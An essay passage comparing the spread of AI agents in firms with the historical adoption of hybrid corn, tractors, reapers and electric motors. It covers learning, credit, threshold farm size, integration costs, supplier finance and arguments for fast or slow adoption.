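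Output tokens are also a poor measure of work. Like Anthropic's automation figures, the 99.8 percent is a share of AI use, not of all work. An agent may generate many more tokens than a chatbot on the same job because it plans, runs commands and corrects its own mistakes. Motor capacity was a poor measure for a similar reason, since unit drive needed several times as much capacity to run the same machines. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the monthly output tokens of the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI rose 13-fold, but Johnston and colleagues did not measure how much more legal work got done.

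## Learning to use the machine

Lawyers and recruiters at OpenAI took about four months to move most of their AI use to agents, even though they had no plant to rebuild. Part of such a delay is learning. People have to find out that a machine works, learn to run it, and work out which production methods suit it. Economists have argued over how much each kind of learning slowed the spread of hybrid corn, the tractor and the electric motor, and each slows agents by a different amount.

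### Finding out that it works

Hybrid corn comes from crossing inbred lines, and farmers could try it on part of a field. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that farmers doubted the seed at first, and almost none planted all their corn land with it the first time. The seed left the experimental stage around 1927. *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* (Ryan and Gross) reports that nearly all Iowa farmers were using it a little over ten years later, but some had started ten years before others. Farmers usually first heard of the seed from salesmen, and then neighbours persuaded them to try it.

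Griliches found that farmers switched to hybrid corn fastest where they gained most. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn everywhere, so farmers on good land gained more bushels. A bigger gain is a stronger incentive and is easier to notice. If hybrids yield 20 percent more, the gain is 8 bushels an acre on land that produces 40 and 4 bushels on land that produces 20. Each harvest took a year, and if weather and soil cause equally large random differences in both places, the farmer on the poorer land needs four times as many comparisons to be equally sure, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain.

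Farmers probably delayed adopting the seed more because they doubted it than because they hadn't heard of it. *The Spread of Innovations through Social Learning* tests both explanations on Griliches's data. In one, farmers adopt as soon as they hear of the seed from someone else. In the other, they wait until other farmers' results outweigh their own initial doubts, which are stronger in some farmers than in others. The explanation based on doubt fits considerably better.

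The doubters may also have been right. Griliches took the 15 to 20 percent advantage from sources published in 1940 or later, and Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, objects that none of them examined the early 1930s. In the Iowa agricultural experiment station's field trials from 1926 to 1940, hybrids outyielded ordinary corn almost every time. But farmers had to buy hybrid seed, while they could save ordinary seed from their own crop, and Sutch concludes that hybrids had no clear economic advantage even in 1936. In Sutch's account, early adopters were responding to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the largest hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. Later adopters had seen one hybrid survive the droughts of 1934 and 1936, and newer varieties kept improving. If Sutch is right, some of the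 delay that Griliches attributed to learning was a sensible wait for better seed, much like the corn farmer's wait for the Farmall.

A firm can test an agent much faster than a farmer could test seed. It can run the agent on a hundred old invoices in an afternoon and compare the results with the known answers. Tests take longer when mistakes show up late, such as a badly drafted contract clause that matters only once the parties are in a dispute.

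### Acquiring the skill

Farmers used to horses had to learn to start and steer a tractor and keep it in repair. Those who already owned a car had some practice, and others could leave the repairs to an implement dealer or a mechanic in town. It is hard to say how much a shortage of mechanics slowed the spread of tractors, because the evidence is indirect.

*Technology Adoption* compares American states and finds that some were consistently quick to take up effective innovations, including hybrid corn, tractors and, decades later, beta blockers for heart attacks. The quick states tended to have high rates of high school graduation in 1928 and strong social capital, roughly the trust and local ties that help people cooperate. Income per person didn't explain the pattern. Neither can mechanical skill, since hybrid corn required none. Education may have made people better at judging new things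 in general, though a comparison of states can't rule out some other difference. For the tractor, Manuelli and Seshadri reproduce the national adoption curve without assuming any learning, so a shortage of skill probably mattered little nationally, unless its effect is hidden in the large differences between years that Olmstead and Rhode's regressions leave unexplained.

In factories, electricity seems to have reduced the skill that many jobs needed. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) finds that within ten years of electricity's arrival, industries that used a lot of power and had access to hydropower employed a smaller share of medium-skill workers, mainly craftsmen, and a larger share of low-skill ones. The difficult learning fell to the engineers and managers who had to decide how to use the motors. AI agents are similar in that anyone who can write a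 clear request can start one, but deciding which jobs to give it and noticing when it has gone wrong takes much more knowledge.

### Working out the method

Someone had to design a printing press that ran well on its own motor before any printer could buy one. In *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, Goldfarb (2005) examines how much such engineering problems delayed the adoption of electric motors in urban transit, printing and paper making between 1880 and 1930. Goldfarb identifies when engineers found a workable electric solution to a particular problem in each industry, then compares adoption before and after that date. The long lags came from the technical difficulty of each application, and electrification was generally rapid once a solution existed. Goldfarb contrasts this explanation with those based on slow-spreading information or the cost to users of adapting.

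The test depends on dating each solution without looking at adoption, since otherwise a slow start would count as proof that no solution existed. Griliches had the same problem with corn. He dated the arrival of good seed in a district to the year when 10 percent of its corn land was hybrid, then checked that date against yield tests. It closely matched the year when hybrids first clearly beat ordinary corn there. Goldfarb's three industries are also a small sample, but they suggest that a national curve can look slow because it adds together many fast ones that began at different times, as the regional tractor curves did.

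The economists Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe instead explain the delay by what happens inside the plant. Their model, in *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy* (2007), is the best-known account of electrification as a problem of learning. It has two main assumptions, according to a summary of an earlier version by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2003). The first is that new technology comes built into new equipment, so an owner must replace old equipment to get it. The second is that a plant becomes more productive as it ages, because its staff learn to run that particular plant better. An owner who replaces a plant therefore loses what its staff have learned about the old technology.

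In an invented example of this effect, output is the quality of the equipment multiplied by a factor for what the staff know. A steam plant has equipment of quality 100, and learning has raised its output by half, to 150. An electric plant has equipment of quality 120, but its staff start with no experience. Learning can eventually raise its output by half too, and the table shows its output in the first six years.

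| Year | Old steam plant | Electric plant, 10 years to learn | Electric plant, 5 years to learn | Electric plant, 10 years to learn, half the old knowledge still useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 120 | 120 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 126 | 132 | 156 |
| 3 | 150 | 132 | 144 | 162 |
| 4 | 150 | 138 | 156 | 168 |
| 5 | 150 | 144 | 168 | 174 |
| 6 | 150 | 150 | 180 | 180 |

If learning takes ten years, the owner who switches loses 90 units of output over five years before catching up, on top of the cost of the building. If it takes five years, the loss is 54 units over three years. An owner whose steam plant has just opened loses no output, because the steam plant makes 100 and the electric plant makes 120 at once. Faster learning does not always help, though, because the owner of a steam plant only five years old then loses as much by switching as the owner of a much older one.

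Atkeson and Kehoe set the speed of learning from data on the life cycle of American manufacturing plants, rather than choosing it to fit the motor's adoption curve. The data have to come from later plants because the factory census forms of the time are lost, so the model assumes that factories in 1900 learned at a similar speed. The earlier version produces a transition about as slow as the real one to electric motors, which took 31 to 37 years. A standard model without plant-level learning predicts a rapid transition.

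Their conclusion is narrower than its use in forecasts suggests. They find that a new technology will spread this slowly only if firms already know a great deal about the old one. In the earlier version, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, information technology spreads quickly because computers go out of date so fast that firms gain little experience with any of them, and so lose little by scrapping them.

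Fiszbein and colleagues offer evidence against long learning delays. They studied 156 industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940, and compared the productivity gap between energy-intensive industries and others in counties within 70 kilometres of an early hydroelectric plant, where power was cheap, with the gap in counties farther away. By 1900 productivity in energy-intensive industries was already growing faster near hydropower. By 1920 the gap between an industry a quarter of the way from the top in energy use and one a quarter of the way from the bottom had widened by about 10 percent more near hydropower than farther away. Factories near hydropower also changed their workforce and used more capital within ten years. When the researchers compared industries without taking location into account, they found the familiar long lags.

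That suggests the main obstacle in most places was a lack of cheap power, and that reorganisation followed quickly once it arrived. This doesn't completely contradict the model, because a big enough gain can outweigh lost experience. If the electric plant in the example began at 150 instead of 120, its owner would lose nothing by switching. Overall, the evidence suggests that learning inside the plant mattered most where electricity was only slightly better than steam, and that many other owners were waiting for a suitable machine or cheap power.

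### What firms can copy about agents

Factory owners could not copy each other's layouts exactly, because their buildings, machines and products differed. Engineering journals explained the principles, but each owner had to work out how to apply them. By contrast, much of what a firm learns about running an agent is stored in files that another firm can copy in minutes.

| What a firm has learned | Can another firm copy it? | What the other firm still has to do |
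|---|---|---|
| Written instructions for a common task | Yes | Change them to fit its own rules |
| Connections to widely used software | Yes, if it uses the same software | Grant access and set permissions |
| Working settings, such as which steps need approval | Yes | Decide how much risk it accepts |
| Exceptions, clients' habits and in-house standards | No | Get its own staff to write them down |
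| A sense of when the agent's output looks wrong | Only partly | Use the agent on its own work |

Suppose a wholesaler's clerk knows that one client is allowed to pay after 60 days although the contract says 30, and that another disputes every first invoice. No other firm's files contain this. If the clerk writes it down, every agent the wholesaler runs can use it, whereas the firm would have to explain it again to each new employee. So most of the effort is in getting people to write down what they know, and as Bryan points out, some have reasons not to.

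This division resembles hybrid corn more than the factory. Breeders could use the same method of crossing inbred lines everywhere, but they had to develop new hybrids for each locality. In parts of Iowa and Illinois, 10 percent of the corn land was hybrid by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. Hybrids spread faster east and west than north and south, because a variety suits places with a similar growing season. Seed companies went first to the districts that grew the most corn. Publicly funded experiment stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin did more of the local breeding than the size of their states' corn crop would suggest, so farmers there got good seed sooner.

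Instructions written for one insurer will probably work for another with the same software and regulator, but much less well for a hospital. If suppliers of agents behave as the seed companies did, they will adapt their products first for large groups of similar firms. An unusual business may then wait a long time unless a trade association or public body adapts an agent for it.

Even when copies are easy to make, people may not use them, as the low use of skill files outside OpenAI shows. But a firm that adopts agents keeps much more of its old knowledge than a factory that gave up steam, because its staff still know the clients, the products and the law. This resembles the last column of the invented example, where the new plant matched the old one from the first year. Atkeson and Kehoe's reason for a slow transition is therefore weaker for agents than for motors, except where a firm's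 knowledge is mostly about its own forms and procedures.

### Learning after the purchase

The August 2026 study by Chatterji and colleagues gives some evidence of what organisations do after they buy AI. It covers organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large workplaces, between January 2024 and March 2026. The amount of text ChatGPT generated for them, measured in output tokens, grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew about fourfold among organisations that had bought the product by June 2025, so about half of the total growth came from existing customers.

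Usage sped up in early 2026 among all existing customers at once, whether they had bought ChatGPT two years earlier or only a few months before. If the increase had come from each organisation learning after its purchase, usage should have taken off at a similar time after each purchase. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that something affected customers broadly. It could have been better models, new features, or methods that organisations copied from one another, which would be a different kind of learning. The token counts can't separate these explanations.

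A second part of the study covers 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages, six months after purchase. At the average organisation, managers and directors made up about 24 percent of weekly users, and engineers and other technical staff about 11 percent. Early-career workers and trainees made up only 7 percent, but they sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same organisation, while managers and executives sent fewer. The heaviest users thus tend to have had the least time to learn the firm's exceptions. The figures don't show what share of junior staff used ChatGPT, because they include only people who used it that week and many users had no recorded job title.

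Many users brought specialised work such as legal questions and market research to ChatGPT, but it accounted for relatively few of the messages. That looks like the way Iowa farmers tried hybrid seed on a small part of their land. It could also mean that a legal question takes fewer messages than a report. The study measured use only once after purchase, so it can't show whether the same people later moved more of their specialised work to ChatGPT. It also did not measure whether anyone's work improved.

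Firms that had spent more in the past on overhead, which includes management and training, were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise. Among American public companies, those with twice as much accumulated overhead spending per employee were about 1.4 percentage points more likely to buy it. This could mean that firms with better-organised staff expected to learn faster. But the association halved and was no longer statistically significant when Chatterji and colleagues left out technology and research-intensive industries.

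### Whether new models make old lessons useless

A farmer could use what he had learned about a tractor for as long as it ran, but AI companies replace their models every few months, and some of what users have learned goes out of date. A prompt that works around a particular weakness is useless once a new model fixes it, and may even get in the way. Staff notes about clients and exceptions stay useful, and a better model may make better use of them.

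Hybrid corn also kept changing. Sutch reports that when researchers planted 41 varieties sold between 1934 and 1989 side by side, they found that each year of breeding had added about 1.2 bushels an acre. Farmers who bought new seed did not have to relearn how to grow corn every season, but to get the full benefit they occasionally had to change their methods, by using more fertiliser, planting more densely and giving up the horse, which needed wide paths between the rows.

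There is no sign in the ChatGPT figures that new releases set experienced organisations back, since older customers' use sped up along with everyone else's. In the Atkeson and Kehoe model, firms even adopt new technology faster when what they have learned goes out of date quickly, because they have less to lose by switching. But a firm whose lessons expire too soon may never get the full benefit of any version.

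A firm's evidence that it can trust an agent goes out of date soonest. Lijo calculates that a firm needs a long error-free run before it stops checking an agent's work, but that run is little evidence about a different model. A firm that saved old cases with known answers can test the new model on them in a day, while one that relied on its reviewers' impressions has to start checking again from the beginning.

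## Credit, the size of the user and renting

A firm that rents an AI model can switch to another next month. A farmer who wanted a tractor usually had to buy one, and it cost as much on a 40-acre farm as on a 400-acre farm. Historians have therefore suspected that tractors spread slowly because farms were too small and farmers could not borrow. If so, agents should spread faster, and small firms should adopt them as readily as large ones, although large firms are ahead so far.

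### The threshold size

The standard analysis comes from Paul David's 1966 study of an older machine, the horse-drawn reaper, which cut grain. Two inventors patented reapers in 1833 and 1834, but farmers did not buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s. David concluded that most American farms had been too small for the machine to be practical, according to *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016).

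The threshold size is the smallest farm for which owning the new machine is cheaper than keeping the old method. A reaper costs its owner the same each year however little it cuts, but it saves some labour on every acre. So

threshold acreage = yearly cost of owning the machine ÷ saving per acre

In an invented example, a reaper costs $150, and wear and interest each cost 10 percent of that a year, or $30 in all. Cutting an acre costs $1 in wages by hand and 40 cents with the reaper. The reaper saves 60 cents an acre, so it lowers total costs on farms with more than 50 acres of grain. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

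| Change | Yearly cost of owning | Saving per acre | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | $0.60 | 50 acres |
| Wages rise by a quarter | $30 | $0.75 | 40 acres |
| A better reaper needs half the labour | $30 | $0.80 | 38 acres |
| Interest is 30 percent | $60 | $0.60 | 100 acres |

The last row shows the effect of credit. *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70* (Pomfret, 1974) estimates that one reaper could cut about 110 acres in a season, so at 30 percent interest the machine would have to work for nearly the whole harvest to pay for itself. One maker charged close to that rate in 1860, asking $135 in cash or $145 in three payments over six months, which *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870* (Olmstead, 1975) calculates as 29 percent a year. But because the loan was short, it added only $10 to the price.

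In David's account, grain growing moved in the 1850s to the Midwest, where farms were larger. Railway building there pushed up wages in the same decade, which lowered the farm size at which a reaper was worth buying.

Adoption can also follow an S-curve without farmers learning from each other, if the acreage at which a reaper is worth owning falls. Suppose 20 farms in 100 have more than 50 acres of grain and another 25 have between 40 and 50. If wages rise by a quarter and the threshold falls from 50 acres to 40, the number of farms that should own a reaper jumps from 20 to 45. The same rise would have added few buyers when the threshold was far above the size of most farms. Pomfret applied this reasoning to the full range of farm sizes in Ontario, and his estimates followed the spread of reapers. Improvements to the reaper mattered most, followed by growth in grain acreage, then changes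 in wages and prices. David had compared the threshold only with the average farm and had put prices first.

Olmstead objected that farmers did not have to buy alone. In the example, two neighbours with 30 acres each would together pass the 50-acre threshold. In a sample from the sales ledgers of McCormick, the best-known maker, farmers bought 24 percent of the reapers jointly in 1854 and 23 percent in 1859. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, later found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early buyers, and attributed this to local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaper services. Pomfret looked into rentals and cooperation in Ontario and found nothing that invalidated the model, so sharing may have mattered more in some places than in others.

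### Did farmers lack credit?

Sally Clarke used the threshold model, with the threshold at 100 acres, to estimate that only about half of the Corn Belt farmers who should have had a tractor in 1929 owned one. In *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity* (1991), she blames financial barriers. Horses ate what the farm grew, but a tractor required cash for fuel and often for loan payments, and farmers could not know what next year's corn would sell for. In Clarke's data, among farms above the threshold, tractors were less common in places where farmers held less cash and carried more mortgage debt.

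The share of Corn Belt farmers with tractors rose from 25 to 40 percent during the Depression, when buying one should have been harder. Clarke credits two parts of the New Deal, President Roosevelt's recovery programme. The Commodity Credit Corporation lent farmers money against their crops at a rate that worked as a minimum price, which made their income safer. The Farm Credit Administration offered them cheaper and longer loans.

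Clarke (1992), in *"Innovation" in U.S. Agriculture*, describes how farm loan terms improved. In the 1920s farmers paid about 6 percent interest, and only one farm loan in twelve ran for more than ten years. In the 1930s the Federal Land Banks lent at 3.5 to 4 percent for 30 to 40 years, and private lenders had to improve their terms to compete. After the Second World War half of mortgages ran for more than ten years. These were mostly loans on land, but a farmer with lower mortgage payments had more cash left for machinery.

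Gross doubts that lack of credit explains the lag. Farmers in North and South Dakota led the country in buying tractors in the 1920s, although wheat prices had collapsed and foreclosure rates there were near 50 percent. About 80 percent of Midwestern farms had a car before 1930, often bought for cash, but only 25 percent had a tractor. Ford and International Harvester also lent their customers money to buy.

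The Dakotas are weaker evidence than they look, because the wave of foreclosures shows that many farmers had been able to borrow. Wheat growers also had more to gain from a tractor than corn growers, so they might buy one on terms that a corn grower would refuse. Farmers' car purchases are harder for Clarke to explain, since a family that could pay cash for a car could probably have paid for at least part of a small tractor. Many of the farmers Clarke counts as held back may also have been waiting for general-purpose tractors to become common.

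Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen (2005), in *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s*, tested the New Deal explanation on 3,018 counties. In a simple comparison with enough controls, counties that received more federal farm loans did not add tractors any faster. But officials tended to send help to struggling places, where farmers were buying little, which could hide a real effect. The researchers therefore used only differences in funding that they could trace to politics and geography, such as a congressman's committee seat or a county's position within its state. By this method, each extra $10 of loans per farm resident left a county with about 5 percent more tractors by the end of the decade. Payments to farmers for planting less had a smaller and statistically uncertain effect.

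The loan estimate is fragile, because it nearly doubles with controls for farm size and tenancy. Fishback (2018), in *The Newest on the New Deal*, says only that the crop payments appear to have accompanied the spread of machinery, at the expense of farm workers' jobs. Easier credit probably sped up tractor buying in the 1930s, but that does not mean a lack of easy credit caused the gap in 1929.

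### Larger farms bought tractors, and tractors made farms larger

The threshold model takes the size of a farm as given, which Olmstead and Rhode think is its main mistake. In an Illinois survey of 1916, about a third of the owners who called their tractors profitable had taken on more land, adding 120 acres on average. In the Dakotas 44 percent had, adding 139 acres on average. A farmer with 80 acres might therefore have bought a tractor while planning to work 200, yet under the model the purchase would be an error.

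Tractor thresholds are also hard to calculate. Historians disagree about whether the tractor or the horse had the higher fixed cost, the cost that stays the same however much work is done, because horses have to eat on idle days too. The two methods cost about the same between the wars, so a small change in an assumed price moves the threshold a long way. Even a tractor that cost more per acre than horses could raise a family's income if it let them plow more land in the few weeks when the soil was right.

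To separate the effect of farm size on tractor ownership from the reverse effect, Olmstead and Rhode estimated two equations together, one explaining tractor ownership and the other cropland per farm. They used figures for every state in eight years between 1920 and 1959. The measure of ownership is again the odds, the ratio of farms with a tractor to farms without.

- Ten percent more cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor by about 8 percent.
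- A 10 percent rise in the odds led to about 2.4 percent more cropland per farm.

Where half of farms have tractors, an 8 percent rise in the odds raises the share only to about 52 percent. Cropland per farm grew by about half between 1920 and 1960, which explains about 8 percent of the rise in adoption, compared with 22 percent for tractor and fuel costs. Farm size therefore helps explain who bought first, but it explains very little of why nearly everyone eventually bought.

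Tractors also made farms larger over time. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that without the tractor the average American farm in 1960 would have had 239 acres instead of 297. The calculation relies on their estimate of the labour that tractors saved and assumes that total farmland would have been the same.

### Hiring the machine

A farmer could also use a tractor without owning one, by paying a neighbour who had one to plow or thresh. Olmstead and Rhode report that this custom work accounted for about 44 percent of the plowing that gasoline tractors did in the western United States and Canada between 1905 and 1909. In studies from 1915 to 1922, 40 percent or more of tractors did some custom work. Owners of small farms were the most likely to offer it, because they had the most spare capacity.

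The reaper example shows why both sides gain. A farmer with 20 acres of grain saves only $12 a year with a machine that costs $30 a year to own. If the same farmer also cuts 40 acres for neighbours at 90 cents an acre, of which 40 cents pays for labour, that brings in another $20, and the total of $32 covers the cost of owning the reaper. The neighbours save 10 cents an acre and don't have to spend $150 on a reaper.

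Custom work had a drawback at any price, because neighbours wanted their fields plowed in the same weeks and the last in line might plant late. That was a good reason to buy a tractor even when hiring was cheaper, though the purchase will look like a mistake in a calculation of cost per acre.

Factories could rent power mostly without waiting their turn. A central station, a large power plant that sold electricity to many customers, could serve a printer in the morning and streetcars in the evening. The printer paid only for motors and current, and no longer had to buy a steam engine and boiler or pay someone to tend them. By 1919, according to Devine's figures, factories were buying more than half of the power for their motors.

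The fixed cost had shifted to the utility, which had to pay for power stations and transmission lines before it could sell any power. Few local companies could raise that much. Many came under the control of holding companies, which owned shares in large numbers of local utilities and sold their own stocks and bonds to investors across the country. Some suppliers also invested in their customers. Damron notes that the Southern Power Company began investing in southern cotton mills in 1905 to win them as users of its electricity.

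A factory could rent power only where the lines ran. Damron finds that North Carolina factories were more likely to electrify if they were near a hydropower plant, but only within 30 kilometres. Corporate factories were also more likely to electrify than those owned by individuals or partnerships, which Damron takes as a sign that some owners could not raise the money. But corporations owned the bigger factories, and most of the difference seems to reflect the amount of capital invested, so it is weak evidence about the effect of legal form itself. Farms waited longest, since a line to a farm served a single customer, and only 10 percent of American farms had electricity by 1930.

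### Large firms lead with agents too

Using an AI agent is closer to pure renting than hiring custom plowing or buying power was. A firm pays by the run or by the month, needs no equipment beyond the computers it already has, and can buy from anywhere with an internet connection. The threshold argument implies that a bakery should be able to use an agent as cheaply as a bank.

Larger firms are more likely to use AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. In the spring of 2026, 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 32 percent of those with 100 to 249 and fewer than 20 percent of those with four or fewer. Between December and May, the rate rose among firms with 20 or more employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. Industry does not fully explain the gap between large and small firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 50 to 60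 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI, compared with about 40 percent of all information firms and 34 percent of all finance firms.

Agents show a similar gap. In McKinsey's survey, published in August 2026, 40 percent of large organisations were scaling agents, compared with 22 percent of smaller ones.

Part of the gap exists simply because large firms have more employees. If one worker in twenty took up AI at random, a firm of four would have a user 19 percent of the time, and a firm of 250 would almost always have one. Large firms are therefore more likely to count as AI users even if their employees use it no more than anyone else's. A fair comparison would use the share of work that AI does at firms of each size, but nobody has published that.

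Small firms also seem to have started catching up. Between early May and the start of November 2026, the Census rate for all firms rose from about 20 to 25 percent. Most of the new users must have been small, because roughly nine in ten American employers have fewer than 20 workers, and larger firms alone could have produced the rise only if their rate had jumped by almost 50 points.

### Integration as the new fixed cost

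What remains of the gap could come from the cost of connecting an agent to a firm's own systems, which the firm pays however often the agent runs. Renting the model does nothing to reduce it. The threshold formula still applies, with runs in place of acres:

runs needed per year = yearly cost of integration ÷ gain per run

Suppose that connecting an agent costs $60,000 and the connection lasts three years, which comes to $20,000 a year. Task A in the earlier example gained $40 a run, so a firm needs 500 runs a year, or about ten a week, to break even. An insurer may have that many in a morning. A four-person office that does the task twice a week would gain only about $4,000 a year, too little to justify connecting the agent.

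| How the office gets the agent | Yearly fixed cost | Runs needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for its own integration | $20,000 | 500 |
| Uses a ready-made connection in software it already has | $2,000 | 50 |
| Shares one integration with 19 similar offices | $1,000 | 25 |

The numbers are invented, but the last two rows describe arrangements that already exist for other software. An accountant who connects an agent to the bookkeeping program all the practice's clients use is doing custom work. The clients get most of the benefit without paying for integration themselves. These clients might truthfully tell the Census that they do not use AI, just as a farmer who hired a tractor did not count as having one.

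The evidence that integration holds small firms back is weak. Businesses name unbudgeted integration work as a leading cause of overspending on agents, but those firms went ahead despite it. If integration were the main barrier, the gap between large and small firms should be wider for agents than for AI in general, because a chatbot needs almost no integration. It isn't obviously wider. Large organisations scale agents at 1.8 times the rate of smaller ones in McKinsey's survey, while the largest firms use AI at about twice the rate of the smallest in the Census. This comparison is weak evidence, because the two surveys sort firms by size differently and McKinsey's smaller organisations are probably much larger than a four-person office. Large firms also have more staff who can experiment and more repetitive office work to hand over, which could also explain the gap.

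### The supplier's credit

Renting moves the borrowing from the user to the supplier. A Corn Belt farmer who bought a tractor on credit owed the payments even if the price of corn collapsed. A firm that rents agents can cut its bill when its sales fall, leaving the AI company and its backers with the data centres that run the models.

These companies spend far more than their customers pay them. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Investors cover the difference. The loss does not prove that OpenAI sells its agents' work below cost, since it also spends heavily on developing new models. But if investors became unwilling to cover such losses, prices would probably rise. The increase would hardly affect a firm with work like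 task A, where the run is a small part of the cost, but it would matter to firms that spend thousands of dollars a month on agents for each programmer.

The electricity industry had such a crisis in 1932, when the holding companies of Samuel Insull, one of the industry's largest groups, collapsed. Investors lost heavily, but the power stations kept running and motors continued to spread in factories through the 1930s. AI users would have less protection, because AI chips are out of date within a few years while a power station lasts for decades. A long interruption in finance would soon leave them with old machines.

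The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the year to mid-2026, counting all the chips sold so far (*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, 2026). Newer chips account for much of the increase, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. If agents did 1 percent of office work today and their work grew 4.6-fold a year, they would do about 21 percent in two years. Their work will probably grow more slowly than the capacity, because agents that plan and correct themselves use more computing for each job.

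Suppliers also need somewhere to build data centres. On November 3, 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states and went against the industry in nearly all of them (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, Political Wire, 2026). Opponents complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A refusal does little harm to a town's own firms. The mills that Damron studied gained from a hydropower plant only if they were within 30 kilometres of it, whereas a firm can use an agent that runs on chips in another state. Local votes would slow the spread of agents only if so many places refused that suppliers could not build enough anywhere, and there is no sign of that in the growth of capacity up to mid-2026.

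## Whether AI agents can speed up their own adoption

An AI agent can do some of the work needed to introduce it to an office, whereas a tractor could not redesign a farm, arrange a loan or teach its driver to steer. An agent can write the code that connects it to a company's accounts, move records out of an old database, draft a training course and test a new procedure on last year's cases. Agents already do work like this for programmers. Johnston and colleagues found that configuring applications and checking changes were common jobs for Codex. They also found that the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one job that would take an expert more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

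Agents may be able to speed up their own adoption, which is the most serious objection to forecasting their spread from that of tractors and electric motors. Much of the delay in adopting those machines came from work that farmers, factory owners and engineers had to do without the machines' help.

### The case for fast adoption

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of the argument in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to build a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a firm like a new remote employee, reads its documents, writes to colleagues and uses the same software. The firm would have little to rebuild, since it already knows how to take on staff. Connecting weaker models takes a lot of tedious work, and many firms may not have finished it when the drop-in worker arrives, so the agent's economic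 effect could come as a sudden jump.

The closest parallel in the motor's history is the mill at Taftville, which put one motor in the basement and left its looms as they were. The change was quick but saved little, because powering the machines made up only about a twentieth of production costs. Wages are a far larger share of an office's costs, so an agent that took over a person's tasks with nothing else reorganised could save much more than a motor that replaced a steam engine, provided that nobody had to spend hours reviewing its work. But the agent would start out knowing as little as any new employee, and would have to learn the exceptions to the firm's usual procedures from people who, as Bryan argues, may have reasons not to share them.

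Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI "take-off", the period in which AI goes from human-level to far greater ability, adds a reason to expect better agents soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, explains that AI in the model does part of the research that produces the next AI systems. Those systems arrive sooner and can do more of the research, which brings the following ones sooner still. The model's user has to make assumptions about how readily AI replaces human researchers, how fast computing gets cheaper and how fast training becomes more efficient. Under a wide range of assumptions, AI may go from speeding up research slightly to being able to replace researchers altogether in a few years rather than decades.

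The result of Davidson's model depends mostly on its assumptions about how much research AI can automate, and how quickly, and Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has systematically replicated the model. It also describes what AI can do rather than how many firms use it. It matters for adoption because faster research would shorten the wait for better products. Farmers spent years waiting for a better tractor, and International Harvester took about six years to develop the Farmall and put it on general sale. Iowa and Illinois then took another fifteen years to catch up with the wheat states in tractor use, and the model doesn't cover that part of the delay.

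### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which they consider transformative. They argue that diffusion lags decades behind invention in uses where mistakes are dangerous.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. In medicine, their main example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. An agent could prepare a trial's paperwork in an afternoon, but patients would still have to take the drug long enough to show whether it works.

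Kapoor and colleagues do not treat such delays as fixed. They ask whether researchers could do more of the testing by computer simulation and whether regulators could work differently, and they criticise people who want to preserve existing institutions for their own sake. So they would expect adoption to speed up if institutions reformed, but they don't expect better AI to bring that about by itself.

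The history of the electric motor supports the case for slow adoption of AI agents less than its reputation suggests. Fiszbein and colleagues found that factories near cheap hydropower changed their workforce and equipment within ten years, and Goldfarb found that electrification was usually rapid once engineers had solved an industry's particular technical problem. If both are right, much of the delay came from missing power lines and unfinished engineering, and agents may do engineering faster. The case for slow adoption is much stronger where someone outside the firm, such as a regulator, court or customer, has to agree.

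Sarma and colleagues call people who doubt that advanced AI will quickly transform the economy "economic skeptics." These skeptics may expect the transformation in the 2040s or later, though some of them expect human-level AI soon. A forecaster could therefore accept all of Davidson's model and still expect AI to spread slowly.

### The stages that agents cannot shorten

How much agents could speed up the whole process depends heavily on the parts they can't speed up. Suppose a technology has a lag of 30 years: 12 for rebuilding workplaces, 8 for learning, 6 for supplying the machines and their power, and 4 for finance. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such a split for tractors or motors. If agents make a stage *k* times faster, a stage of *t* years takes *t*/*k*, and the new lag is the sum of all the stages after any speedups.

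| Assumption about agents | Rebuilding | Learning | Supply | Finance | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| Learning and finance 10 times faster, rebuilding twice as fast | 6 | 0.8 | 6 | 0.4 | 13.2 |
| The same, but learning and finance take no time | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
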